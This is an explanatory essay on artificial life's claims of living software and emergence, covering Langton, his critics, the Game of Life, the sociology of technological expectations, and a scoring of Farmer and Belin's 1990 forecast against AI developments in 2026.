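# Artificial life's claims of emergence, and what their record says about claims made for AI

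## Artificial life, emergence and the study of technological promises

Artificial life, or ALife, is the study of life through man-made systems that behave like living things, whether built in software, in hardware such as robots, or from chemicals. The American computer scientist Christopher Langton coined the name in 1986, and in 1987 he brought the field's researchers together at a workshop in Los Alamos, New Mexico, on the synthesis and simulation of living systems. The proceedings, published in 1989, contained 25 technical papers and a 40-page annotated bibliography, so a good deal of work existed before it had a common name. Regular conferences followed, and a journal began in 1994.

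Artificial life researchers later said that computer programs could be alive, and that evolution inside a computer could produce novelty without end. People now make similar claims about language models, the programs behind chatbots, and often use the same word, "emergence". How much the older record should count in judging the newer claims depends partly on what the words meant and partly on how promises about technology generally turn out.

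### What the field does

In *Artificial Life*, a survey chapter for a guide to the philosophy of computing, the philosopher Mark Bedau traces the field back to the mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann wanted to understand how anything can reproduce itself, so he designed a very simple formal system that does. He used a cellular automaton, a grid of cells, each in one of a few possible states, which all update at once by a rule that depends only on a cell and its neighbours. Artificial life kept the cellular automaton and the method of studying a process by designing a simple system that carries it out. It also took on a larger ambition, as Langton wanted a science of life as it could be in any setting, while biologists have only life on Earth to study.

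ALife models are usually built from the bottom up. A typical model has many simple agents, each responding to its own surroundings, and no central controller, whereas most AI programs of the time had a controller with access to the state of the whole system. To simulate a flock, a programmer writes rules only for individual birds, then runs the program to see what they do together. Bedau describes such models as explicitly representing one level of the biological hierarchy, such as molecules or organisms, with the aim of producing the behaviour of the next level up without programming it directly. Bedau reports that producing behaviour two levels up had proved difficult.

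### The strong claim and the weak claim

The weak claim, which hardly anyone disputes, is that an artificial system is a useful model of life. The strong claim is that an artificial system is itself alive or truly evolving.

Bedau regards the strong claim about robots or vats of chemicals as mostly a scientific question of whether anyone can find the right materials and put them together. The philosophical dispute is about software, and whether something inside a running computer is the kind of thing that could be alive. Langton argued that it is. Critics, including Howard Pattee and Stevan Harnad, object that a simulated organism is only a description of one, just as a simulated hurricane produces no rain. Defenders answer that a running program is a physical process that uses real resources, and that many ALife programs do not simulate any particular organism.

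Part of the trouble is that biologists and philosophers have no agreed definition of life. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger emphasized metabolism, by which an organism takes in matter and energy and so delays decay. The biologist John Maynard Smith counted as alive any population whose members multiply, pass on their traits and vary. Others, such as Ernst Mayr, preferred a list of typical properties. A program that copies itself with occasional errors meets Maynard Smith's definition fairly easily but hardly meets Schrödinger's. Each definition also has awkward cases. A candle flame has something like a metabolism, and viruses evolve although many biologists hesitate to call them living. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a program and still disagree about whether it is alive. It is easier to measure whether the program is "truly evolving", which is also part of the strong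 claim.

### Emergence, and the glider as an example

Emergence is the appearance in a whole system of a pattern or ability that its parts lack and that nobody built in directly. Bedau finds two ideas in most uses of the word. The emergent thing arises from what lies underneath it, yet is in some sense independent of what lies underneath. These ideas seem close to contradictory, and philosophers have tried to resolve the tension in several ways.

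One definition of emergence, which is too broad, calls a property emergent whenever the whole has it and the parts do not, as water is fluid though a single molecule is not. By this definition the roundness of a circle is emergent, because its points have no shape, yet anyone who knows that all the points lie at the same distance from a centre can work out the roundness at once. Another definition requires the whole to have causal powers that no account of the parts could explain. Bedau sees little evidence that any science has found such powers.

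Bedau's own proposal, weak emergence, sits between the two. A system-level state is weakly emergent if it follows from the starting conditions and the rules governing the parts, but one can derive it only by simulation, that is, by working through all the small interactions one after another. There is no formula that skips to the answer. ("Weak" here has no connection with the weak claim about life. A person can hold the strong claim and think that all emergence is weak.)

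The standard illustration is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton by the mathematician John Conway. The grid is like a huge chessboard on which every cell is either live or dead, and every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. The whole rule is this:

- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are live.
- A live cell dies if it has fewer than two live neighbours or more than three.

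Everything else stays as it was. The pattern below, the glider, starts with five live cells (#) on an otherwise empty grid.

```
Start      Step 1     Step 2     Step 3     Step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At the first step, the cell in the top row and the first cell of the third row die because each has only one live neighbour. The other three live cells have two or three live neighbours and survive. The first cell of the second row and the second cell of the bottom row come alive because each has exactly three. At the second step, the first cell of the second row dies of isolation, with one live neighbour, and the second cell of the third row dies of crowding, with four. The first cell of the third row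 and the third cell of the bottom row come alive. At the third step, the live cell in the second row and the first cell of the third row die, and the second cell of the second row and the last cell of the third row come alive. At the fourth step, the second cell of the second row dies with one live neighbour and the third cell of the third row dies with four. The third cell of the second row and the last cell of the bottom row come alive. The five live cells now form the starting shape again, one square lower and one square further right.

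Left alone, the glider crosses the grid diagonally forever, moving one square every four steps. Cells in the Game of Life only switch on and off and cannot move, and the rule includes nothing about shapes, directions or travel. Few people reading the rule for the first time would guess that it could produce a moving pattern. The individual steps are unsurprising, because each follows from counting the live cells among a cell's eight neighbours and is easy to check by hand. Nothing is added to the system after the start.

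A lone glider is a mild case of weak emergence. Somebody has to work through the first four steps to discover what it does, but can then use a shortcut to predict that after 400 steps it will be 100 squares down and 100 across. Such shortcuts fail when the grid is crowded and gliders collide with other patterns. People have arranged these collisions so that the gliders carry signals and the whole grid works as a general-purpose computer. A classic result in the theory of computing then implies that there is no general method for predicting whether an arbitrary starting pattern will ever die out. One has to run the pattern, and for some patterns that never settles the question.

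On Bedau's account, to call a system weakly emergent is to make a fairly modest claim about it. He accepts that the higher level's independence is a matter of what observers can know in advance, and that the whole acts only through its parts. The definition does not depend on whether anyone is surprised. Gliders no longer surprise a programmer who has watched them for thirty years, but they are still weakly emergent because the rule that produces them has not changed.

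### Open-ended evolution

Open-ended evolution keeps producing new adaptations instead of settling into a fixed or repeating state. Evolution towards a goal, by contrast, can run out of improvements. If a programmer breeds small programs to sort a list, keeping the fastest in each generation and copying them with random changes, the programs improve quickly, then slowly, and stop improving once they are about as fast as a sorting program can be. Evolution on Earth seems to have been open-ended. Single cells gave rise to more complex cells, to animals and plants, and to creatures with language, and each new form of life changed the conditions in which the others lived.

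One reason biologists want open-ended evolution in a computer is that they have only one history of life to study, so they cannot tell whether evolution tends towards complexity by its nature or whether life on Earth happened to go that way. Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the tape of life, and thought that each replay would come out radically different. The philosopher Daniel Dennett expected replays to arrive almost inevitably at intelligent, language-using creatures, because useful features such as eyes have evolved several times. An open-ended evolving system in a computer would let someone run the replay as often as they liked. Bedau cautions that it is hard to make a model that actually generates open-ended evolution, though easy to make one that an onlooker can interpret as open-ended. The informal definition does not distinguish the two, and researchers later devised statistical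 tests to do so.

### How promises about technology behave

People usually make such claims about programs early in the life of a research field, often to an audience with money or jobs to give. Sociologists working on what is called the sociology of expectations have studied how promises about a technology win money, allies and attention, and what happens when nobody keeps them.

European scholars including Borup, Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente developed the idea that expectations shape research as well as forecast its results. The four discussed it in a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006). *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) had already given a compact version. It describes expectations at work at every level, from national policy to the individual scientist, whose picture of what ought to be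 possible guides the choice of measurements and models. Expectations also assign roles, since a vision of a future technology usually includes a part for its users, developers and funders.

Brown and Michael (2003) give a small example in *A Sociology of Expectations*, for which they interviewed people involved in xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. A government regulator told them that the supervising committee included a transplant surgeon but no neurologists, because at the time everybody was thinking of whole organs. This expectation had determined the committee's membership, which left no specialist to speak for other uses of animal tissue, such as in the brain.

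Van Lente's contribution is the promise-requirement cycle, in which an accepted promise becomes a task that researchers are obliged to work on. *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) follows the cycle through a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology and the international race for high-definition television. The cycle begins with a vague promise, for example that membranes will one day separate some substances better than present methods do. If enough people accept the promise, somebody has to fulfil it, and discussion turns to what exactly such a membrane would have to do. Those requirements justify a budget and a project, which gives its members a protected space to work in for a while without showing a product. Their results lead to a new and usually more specific promise, and the cycle starts again. According to Borup and Konrad, the gap between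 promise and performance may shrink over several rounds, though it does not always do so. They also describe a less orderly course, in which expectations grow, collapse more or less suddenly, and later grow again, either much as before or in altered form.

People's trust in a technology's promises varies with their distance from the work behind it, according to MacKenzie (1998) in *The Certainty Trough*, a short chapter that draws on the guidance systems of ballistic missiles. Uncertainty is high among those who run the tests and know how much can go wrong in them. It is lower among committed users, who rely on the results without having produced them, and high again among outsiders and backers of rival technologies. The certainty trough is the dip in the middle when uncertainty is plotted against distance from the making of the knowledge. MacKenzie calls it an oversimplification to suppose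 that the people closest to a technology trust it most and that the ignorant fear it.

Brown and Michael found something close to this pattern among their interviewees, with two differences. Scientists often sound far more certain when raising money than they do in the laboratory, so the same person can move in and out of the trough depending on the audience. The trough had also narrowed over time. In the early 1990s a British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996, but ten years later few of the interviewees had much confidence left.

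Brown and Michael are mainly interested in what people do with promises that have already failed. They describe a common tendency to redefine earlier expectations in hindsight to fit what happened. Their own interviewees mostly admitted to the old optimism but distanced themselves from it. One prominent researcher claimed to have "never really quite understood why people were so optimistic". Others attributed it to commercial pressure or to a single influential scientist. A field's writings from the time are therefore a better guide to what it promised than its members' memories. The evidence is a modest set of interviews and focus groups on one technology, although the interviewees themselves drew comparisons with gene therapy and other fields.

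The same people disagreed about what the disappointment implied for stem cells, which were then the new hope. A kidney surgeon expected stem cells to meet fewer obstacles, because growing human cells, unlike putting a pig's kidney into a human being, does not go against basic biology. A biotechnology researcher expected them to meet the same obstacles, because the pressure to exaggerate in order to raise money was the same. Vicsek has since applied the approach to AI in *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, arguing that expert forecasts about jobs treat the technology as the agent of change and play down how uncertain its effects are.

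The surgeon and the researcher were arguing about what forecasters call a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is to turn out a certain way. Suppose a builder promises to finish a friend's new kitchen in six weeks. One way to judge the promise is to go through the plan, and here the units are in stock, the plumber has a free week and nothing looks difficult. Another is to ask how such jobs usually go. If 15 of the last 20 kitchens in the neighbourhood finished late, a sensible first estimate is a 75 per cent chance that this one will too, and the details of the plan can move that figure up or down. Those 20 kitchens are the reference class. But the friend might reasonably prefer to count only this builder's jobs, and if four out of five of those finished on time, the estimated chance of finishing late falls to 20 per cent. The estimate depends heavily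 on which past cases are counted, which is the chief difficulty in using any past record to judge a new claim.

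## Langton's argument that a computer program could be alive

Christopher Langton made the case for living software in a 1986 paper on cellular automata, and again in the opening essay of the 1989 workshop proceedings. It comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Life is a property of the way matter is organised, and not of the matter itself.
2. A computer can reproduce that organisation.
3. So a process inside a computer can be alive, and need not be a mere imitation of life.

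Langton (1986), in *Studying Artificial Life with Cellular Automata*, argued from biochemistry that because no single molecule in a cell is alive, whatever makes the cell alive must lie in how its molecules interact. Proteins speed up reactions, carry materials, form structures, pass signals and defend against infection, while DNA and RNA store information. Langton wanted an artificial chemistry whose parts did similar jobs but did not have to resemble molecules. He proposed using patterns, such as gliders, that travel across a cellular automaton and change one another when they meet. Because cellular automata can carry out any computation, he thought such patterns could do many of these jobs.

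Langton usually worked with a grid of 64 by 64 cells, which his workstation updated nearly 16 times a second. His examples included a simulated insect colony and a structure that copied itself. From these he concluded only that artificial life was "a distinct possibility" in such machines, but he set the field the more ambitious goal of building models so much like organisms that they would themselves count as living.

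Langton was more certain in his 1989 essay, whose main passages Luis Rocha (2026) quotes in *The logical mechanisms of life*, a set of university lecture notes. Langton assumed that an organism's "logical form" can be separated from its material, and that being alive is a property of the form. His example was a flocking program whose simulated birds are called boids. He wrote that boids are physically nothing like birds, but that flocking boids and flocking birds are two instances of the same thing. He concluded that "Artificial Life will therefore be genuine life", made of different stuff.

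The best support for the idea that life is organisation comes from John von Neumann's work on self-reproduction, which Langton retold in a later version of the essay. Von Neumann imagined a machine that builds whatever a description specifies. Given a description of itself, it builds a second machine, but that machine has no description and so cannot reproduce. The solution is to use the description twice, first as instructions to follow and then as text to copy without interpreting it. Von Neumann worked this out from logic alone, and biologists later found that cells use DNA in the same two ways.

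He also warned that by ignoring what the parts were made of he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", perhaps the more important half. Langton replied that one needs the missing half to explain how life arose from the known laws of chemistry, but not to explain how lifelike behaviour can come from simple parts.

### One biosphere and life as it could be

Langton had a scientific reason for wanting living programs. All known organisms share a common descent, so a feature they all have may be essential to life or an accident inherited from an early ancestor. For example, proteins in living things consist of left-handed amino acids, and nobody can tell from life on Earth alone whether right-handed ones would have worked as well. To study life as it could be, biologists would need other examples. Langton thought they were unlikely to find organisms with a different chemistry soon, so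 he proposed to make some.

A program adds to the sample of known life only if it is alive, so a biologist who doubts that it is alive learns nothing about life in general from the features it lacks. Rocha points out that biologists can recognise organisms on Earth by their shared chemistry and study them without a general theory of life. Deciding which patterns in a computer count as living does require a theory, and the programmer has usually built the program to fit that theory. Even John Maynard Smith, whose definition of life is about as favourable to programs as any, called the field "basically a fact-free science" in a 1995 magazine article that Rocha quotes.

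Silverman and Bullock (2004) observe in *Empiricism in Artificial Life* that more orthodox empirical tools also suffer from dependence on theory, so this alone can hardly disqualify a method. But unlike an artificial life program, a telescope is used to study something its makers did not create. Having only one biosphere to study gives biologists a good reason to want a living program, but it is not evidence that any program is alive.

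### Simulation and realisation

Howard Pattee, a theoretical biologist, challenged the premise about computers in the same 1989 proceedings. He distinguished a simulation, which stands for something else, from a realisation, which does what the thing does. A computer model of a heart pumps no blood, even if it predicts every change in pressure, whereas a plastic heart can keep a patient alive even if it looks quite unlike the original. Making a simulation more accurate therefore does not bring it closer to being a realisation. According to Rocha, though, Pattee thought artificial organisms might count as realisations if they emerged in a program and could measure or categorise their surroundings. Pattee's later essay *The Physics of Symbols* groups Langton's automata with models that disregard elementary physical laws altogether.

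Langton's first premise also resembles a view in the philosophy of mind. Functionalists hold that a state is mental because of the role it plays, and many add that different materials can play the same role. The usual example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* is pain, which creatures with very different bodies might all feel. If minds do not depend on a particular material, perhaps life does not either.

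The philosopher Elliott Sober examined this parallel in *Learning from functionalism* (1992). He accepted computers as aids to thought, like pencil and paper, but pointed out that a computer that calculates the stresses on a bridge is not itself a bridge. His example also shows how little the parallel proves. People build bridges from rope, timber and steel, yet no program is a bridge, because a bridge has to bear weight. Arguing from the variety of possible materials to a program requires the further assumption that the property consists in processing information. That assumption is natural for thinking but much less natural for digestion. It is open to dispute even for minds. Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* argues that a functionalist can reject the familiar view that human-like mental states could run on computers.

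The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad objected that a program's symbols represent numbers, chess moves or organisms only because people interpret them that way. In *Levels of Functional Equivalence in Reverse Bioengineering*, Harnad (1994) described computation as manipulating symbols by rules that respond only to the symbols' shapes. A simulated forest fire may match a real one in every detail, but it is not hot and cannot spread to the trees outside. Harnad did not object to life made from unfamiliar materials. If somebody built creatures that could eat, be eaten, survive and reproduce among natural species, he would see no grounds for denying that they were alive, even if their proteins were right-handed.

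At a robotics meeting in Flanders, Langton asked Harnad to imagine a computer that held all the conditions of the early Earth and the rules of evolution. The simulation would run through single cells, animals and people until it reached a simulated Langton and Harnad having this same conversation. Langton argued that the simulation could include any difference Harnad named between the two worlds. Harnad granted that all of this was possible in principle, but he still refused to conclude that anything in the simulation would be alive. He argued that the simulation would be like an extraordinarily accurate book, and that the living things in it would exist only for a reader.

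This comparison is the weakest point in Harnad's case. A book on a shelf does nothing, while the states of a computer's memory change one another whether or not anybody looks. *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life* (Olson 1997) quotes the philosopher Brian Keeley, who insisted that a computer is a "very down-to-earth physical system" and that its lifelike behaviour comes from its physical properties. When a program copies itself, the second copy occupies memory that other programs can no longer use, even if nobody interprets what happened as copying.

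Eric Olson accepted that this was the most defensible version of the claim, then asked what the organism would be. He argued that it would have to be a physical thing inside the machine, because an abstract pattern of information cannot grow or die. It would be a spidery object made of bits of metal and silicon, which a person could in principle see and weigh. When the program stopped, the organism would die and leave a wiry corpse. Olson called the idea bold but not obviously absurd, though few defenders of living software seem to have had it in mind.

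Real copying still leaves open whether the program does the other things that organisms do. Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, reports that Langton and Thomas Ray, a biologist who wrote a program of self-copying code called Tierra, had an answer ready about energy. Computers need electricity, and if someone pulls the plug the creatures are gone. The philosopher Margaret Boden replied by separating three meanings of metabolism:

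- In the weakest sense it is mere dependence on energy, and programs pass.
- A stricter sense requires each individual to have its own supply of energy, which it spends on behaviour. Two robot "tortoises" that Grey Walter built around 1950 passed this test, since they returned to recharge their batteries, but simulated animals have only a number that stands for energy.
- What biologists normally mean is that an organism uses matter and energy to build and maintain its own body. No program does this.

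Her main example was the computer game *Creatures*, whose pets, called norns, have a virtual biochemistry of 255 chemicals, including hormones, toxins and antibodies. The norns have no actual glucose, and so no actual metabolism.

These critics can all accept that life is a matter of organisation. Harnad and Boden both allow that living things might have an exotic chemistry, and Pattee's distinction is about what a model does. The remaining dispute is over Langton's premise that a computer can reproduce that organisation. Langton uses "organisation" in two senses. In his first premise, it means the organisation of matter, including membranes that hold chemicals in and enzymes that act on them. His premise about computers is plausible only if it means logical form.

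Some properties depend only on logical form. Two programs playing chess play a real game, because chess consists only of moves under rules. Maynard Smith's definition of life as multiplication, heredity and variation makes life rather like chess. If life requires a body that maintains itself, it is more like fire, for which logical form is not enough. Langton argued in 1992, in a passage Olson quotes, that any definition broad enough to cover all known life would also cover some computer processes. A definition that requires metabolism in Boden's strict sense looks like a counterexample, although a defender of Langton's claim can point out that viruses have no metabolism of their own.

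Later papers have not settled whether a computer program could be alive. In *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, Rennard (2004) was sympathetic to the project but called the belief that computation is enough for life a matter of faith. In *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, Chu and Ho (2007) found no convincing example of a living system in a computer and no hard argument that there could never be one.

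### Who held the strong claim

Langton and Ray held outright that a computer program could be alive, and Ray counted as alive anything that copies itself and can evolve without end. Steve Grand, the main designer of *Creatures*, told Boden by e-mail that he viewed its norns as primitive forms of life. Olson lists others who gave the idea at least guarded support, including Keeley, the physicist Steen Rasmussen, the journalist Steven Levy and Pattee. But Bedau, in a survey of the concept of life, places Pattee among those who ridicule the idea. The disagreement probably arose because Pattee's essay considered whether a computer's symbols could serve as an environment for organisms. Olson notes that Pattee did not explicitly endorse this.

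Many people in the field never claimed that a program could be alive. In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, and later Milan Zeleny, worked on programs in which a membrane forms on a grid and repairs itself when it breaks. According to Boden, none of them thought the result was alive, because their theory held that a living thing must have a physical body. She adds that many artificial life researchers also disputed Langton's aim. Times Higher Education described the strong claim as the "often unspoken belief" of one strand of researchers. It is therefore hard to count how many held it, and those who never stated it had no need to retract it.

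Langton himself grew more careful. In *A New Definition of Artificial Life*, about ten years after the founding essay and before he left the field, he wrote that there seemed to be a fundamental barrier between anything people had built and the rich, robust behaviour of organisms. He also conceded that although living things grow, reproduce and respond to their surroundings, an artefact that does so need not be alive, just as a black thing need not be a raven although all ravens are black. The concession undercuts his 1992 argument, which relied on lists of such features. But he still expected people to build machines that would reproduce, evolve purposes of their own and so become a new form of natural life.

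### Creatures and worlds

If the argument was incomplete, something else must have helped to persuade people, and two scholars who studied the researchers looked for it in their language. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles interviewed Ray for *Narratives of Artificial Life* and followed his descriptions of Tierra through articles, lectures and a promotional video by the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. Ray called the first program in a run the "ancestor", and its copies came from a "mother cell". In the video, solid three-part bodies resembling stylised ants multiply on a grid until a death's head removes some of them.

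Tierra displayed a bar chart of the number of programs of each length. To find out what a program was doing, a person had to read its code. Hayles describes a storyteller who first replaces the machine with the functions it performs, then gives those functions bodies. Unlike an animal, which has both genes and a body that behaves, a Tierran program is only its code. Once it is given a body on screen, viewers apply what they believe about bodies, including that something that moves about is pursuing something.

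Hayles acknowledges that Ray designed the system to behave in the ways the biological words describe, so she does not treat them as decoration added later. She also expects researchers to object that the video was an artist's rendering for the public. Both points are reasonable, and a metaphor does not make a claim false. But it can let an audience accept the premise about computers without noticing that it needs an argument.

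Levy (1992), in the opening chapter of *Artificial Life*, also describes coloured shapes on a screen as hungry when green and looking for mates when blue, and says that they see and learn. Boden writes that, strictly, "eat", "food" and "hungry" need inverted commas when applied to a norn, but "learn" does not, because the program does change its behaviour as a result of its history. She also mentions users who mourned individual norns although they could hatch another at the touch of a button.

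Langton and Rasmussen made a larger claim when they spoke of artificial worlds as well as artificial creatures. In Edge's *A Dynamical Pattern*, Langton calls a virtual ecosystem a genuine "nature under glass". In a passage Olson quotes, Rasmussen wrote that an artificial organism must perceive a reality as real to it as ours is to us. Olson compared this with supposing that Tolkien created a planet with hobbits on it by writing a novel. A program does give far more detail than a novel, and it determines what happens in cases its author never considered, but the extra detail does not make the description true of anything.

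The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich studied artificial life researchers for *Silicon Second Nature* (1998) and argued that their artificial worlds drew a good deal from their own society. Their assumptions about family and gender influenced what counted as reproduction or relatedness in a program, and the ecologies they designed resembled competitive markets. This matters for Langton's hope of a wider sample, because a programmer who builds in familiar ideas of competition and then finds competition has learned little about life as it could be.

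### Conway's claim about a large enough board

Steven Levy also recorded John Conway's statement that living things would evolve on a large enough Game of Life board. Martin Gardner had introduced the game to the public in *The Game of Life, Part I* as a solitaire pastime with analogies to a society of organisms, and Conway's statement went well beyond analogy. Conway reasoned similarly about size when he told Plus Magazine that if somebody connected a great many electronic parts at random in a warehouse, the result would probably be a universal computer.

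A rough calculation shows why size matters. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each cell starts live or dead. A glider fits in a block of nine cells, so the probability that a given block holds one in a given position is 1 in 2⁹, or 1 in 512. A board of a few thousand cells will usually start with several. If a self-reproducing pattern needs a million cells to be exactly right, the probability is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The number of cells on a board likely to contain one would have about 301,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. On an infinite random board, the pattern would appear somewhere with probability one. Simpler patterns might evolve into living ones on a much smaller board, but nobody knows how small, or whether they would survive the debris around them.

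Conway's statement is an existence claim. It amounts to the claim that living things appear on a board of some size after some length of time. No finite run can refute this. If a board a thousand cells wide produces nothing in a million steps, a believer can logically ask for a wider board or another million steps. A single success would prove the claim, at least to people who agreed on what counts as living. Langton's conclusion that some process in some computer can be alive has the same form.

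Conway also originally conjectured that no pattern can keep growing without limit, according to LifeWiki's *Conway's Game of Life*. Because this conjecture covered every pattern, one exception was enough to refute it, and Bill Gosper's group found one in 1970, a "gun" that fires gliders forever. To refute Conway's prediction about living things, somebody would have to prove that no pattern on any board is alive, which would first require an agreed definition of life. Conway could have made the prediction testable by running the game if he had given a board size and a number of steps, but he specified only that the board be large enough.

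## Farmer and Belin's 1990 forecast of artificial organisms

J. Doyne Farmer, a physicist at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Alletta Belin, a lawyer, put dates on their prediction, unlike Conway. In *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution* (1990), they forecast that a new class of organisms, alive "under any reasonable definition of the word", was likely to emerge within fifty to a hundred years, or between 2040 and 2090. People would design the first ones, but the organisms would then reproduce and evolve into something different.

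The essay was for a symposium in honour of the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's sixtieth birthday. Gell-Mann had asked the speakers where their efforts would lead in fifty to a hundred years, so the forecast's time span came from his question, not from a measured rate of progress. Later in the essay, Farmer and Belin based a date on the discoveries still needed. They believed that only a few conceptual breakthroughs were missing, in which case artificial life should fully emerge by the middle of the twenty-first century. If the field needed a long series of small, specialised discoveries, it could take much longer.

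Farmer and Belin expected economic demand to produce artificial life whether or not scientists studied it. A NASA study group, for example, had concluded that 100 metric tons of machinery on the Moon would be enough to start a mining operation that built copies of itself. Because they thought artificial life was unavoidable, Farmer and Belin urged people to start shaping it at once, much as an accepted promise becomes a task in Van Lente's cycle. Time's *In Search of Artificial Life* brought Farmer's hopes and fears to a wider public. In the last paragraph of their essay, Farmer and Belin admitted that they had been deliberately provocative and might be wrong.

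### Their criteria for life, and the case of computer viruses

Farmer and Belin doubted that any single property separates the living from the non-living, so they listed eight that they associated with life:

- It is a pattern in space and time, not a particular material object.
- It reproduces, or a related organism does. (Mules are alive but sterile.)
- It stores a description of itself, as organisms do in DNA.
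- It has a metabolism, which turns matter and energy into its own pattern and activities.
- It responds to changes in its surroundings or anticipates them.
- Its parts depend on one another, so it can die.
- It is stable under small disturbances.
- Its lineage can evolve.

Farmer and Belin left growth off their list of life's properties because crystals, rust and garbage dumps also grow. They called the list "far from adequate" and treated life as a matter of degree. This fits badly with their forecast of artificial organisms that would be alive under "any reasonable definition". Someone who requires metabolism in Boden's strict sense could still deny that these organisms were alive.

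Farmer and Belin's main example was the computer virus. A virus copies itself, stores its own description, checks the state of its host machine and stops working if it loses a few of its instructions. It relies on the computer for its metabolism, much as a biological virus relies on a cell. They thought it fell short mainly on the last two criteria, because a random change to its code almost always broke it and programmers wrote its new versions. They concluded that computer viruses were not fully alive, but that somebody would probably eventually create one that could evolve far beyond its initial form.

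In *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, the computer security researcher Eugene Spafford (1994) went through the same list with growth added. He objected that the computer does the copying, so a virus is no more self-reproducing than the blueprints of a photocopier. He also argued that a virus has no metabolism, because the computer would use as much energy running a game. These two objections would also count against biological viruses, which rely on the cells they infect for both copying and metabolism. Spafford's point about evolution is stronger. Some computer viruses scramble their code each time they copy themselves, to escape detection, but their behavior stays the same, and a programmer designed the scrambling. Spafford thought a virus able to evolve would probably be larger than the operating system it infected, and doubted it could run on enough machines.

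Farmer and Belin were also cautious about the artificial worlds of their time, which they thought probably contained no life. They allowed that some of Langton's self-copying patterns might be exceptions, along with the simple self-copying programs that had appeared from partly random beginnings in VENUS. In that system, built by Steen Rasmussen and colleagues, programs mutate and compete in a memory where every location receives a steady supply of "resources". Most self-copying patterns broke at the slightest change, and the sturdier ones stopped evolving while they were still simple. Thomas Ray soon took up this problem with Tierra.

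### The hardware estimate

Farmer and Belin thought that artificial life in computers still needed advances in both hardware and software, and that hardware was much easier to predict. Computing power had so far grown about a thousandfold every twenty years, doubling roughly every two years. They extended that rate over forty years to forecast computers a million times as powerful by about 2030.

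They estimated the raw power of a human brain from the number of its neurons and the speed at which each one switches:

10¹⁰ neurons × 100 bits per second = 10¹² bits per second

Farmer and Belin expected computers to reach this level by about 2025. They did not say how fast a computer of 1990 was, but at their growth rate speed would increase about 180,000-fold over 35 years, which implies a starting speed of roughly 5.6 million bits a second.

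Farmer and Belin admitted that the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000. Such an error matters less than one might expect, because under exponential growth the delay depends on the logarithm of the error:

delay in years = 20 × log₁₀(error) ÷ 3

The date depends on the logarithm of the brain's computing power, so a brain 1,000 times as powerful as Farmer and Belin supposed would delay it by only twenty years. The usual modern count of about 86 billion neurons is nearly nine times theirs and would delay the date by about six years.

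The date is much more sensitive to the rate of growth. Multiplying computing power by 180,000 takes between 17 and 18 doublings. If each doubling took three years instead of two, computers would need about 52 years to reach the brain's level and would get there in 2042. A one-year error in the doubling time therefore shifts the date almost as much as a thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power.

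Computers have passed both marks. An ordinary graphics card now performs trillions of operations a second, each on several bits. The fastest supercomputers performed at most tens of billions of operations a second in 1990 and now perform more than 10¹⁸, a gain of well over a millionfold. 10¹² bits a second may not be a good measure of a brain, since it ignores the thousands of connections each neuron has, but the forecast of artificial organisms hardly depends on that. A bacterium is alive and far simpler than a brain, and Farmer and Belin thought that computers in 1990 might already be powerful enough to simulate its essential information processing. They expected software to be a tighter limit than hardware.

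### The forecast in late 2026

Farmer and Belin wrote that small changes break ordinary programs, whereas organisms tolerate change and can evolve. They named several things software would need to support life that evolves as freely as biological life. The table gives scores for these needs and the essay's main predictions.

| Part of the forecast | Date given | Score in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
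| Computers a million times as powerful as in 1990 | About 2030 | Met early |
| A computer with the raw power of a brain | About 2025 | Met, by their measure |
| The whole human genome sequenced | Possibly by 2000 | Nearly met: a draft in 2000, a fuller version in 2003 |
| Programs that learn from experience | None | Met |
| Programs that write other programs | None | Met |
| Goal-seeking in ill-specified settings | None | Largely met |
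| Software that adds to itself to meet its own needs | None | Partly met |
| A computer virus that evolves far beyond its initial form | "Eventually" | Unmet, with no due date |
| Artificial organisms that reproduce and evolve freely | 2040–2090, or by about 2050 if few breakthroughs are missing | Not yet due |
| Organisms alive under any reasonable definition | The same | Too vague to score |
| The most significant event since human beings emerged | The same | Too vague to score |

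The evidence is clearest for programs that write programs. Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the code (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Ghosh reported in June that Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, said Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's new production code (*80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*, 2026).

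*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) describes an AI agent that learns from experience by revising its own instructions, skills and memory during a single run. It can also combine these revisions with updates to the underlying model without restarting its task.

Farmer and Belin did not say how ill-specified a setting had to be, which makes goal-seeking harder to score. Research is a good example of such a setting, because nobody can list in advance the experiments worth running. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) recounts OpenAI's announcement that about 10,000 of its agents had reached a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a celebrated question about the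 equations of fluid flow, in about 88 hours and verified it by computer in another 17. That achievement is more famous but a weaker example, because the goal was exact, although the agents had to find their own route.

Lo and Zhao also mention the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system in which coding agents modify their own code, test the results and keep the successful versions for later generations. The software adds to itself, though hardly in response to its own needs. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points out that an agent's chance of producing offspring depends largely on its scores in two groups of programming tasks that people set.

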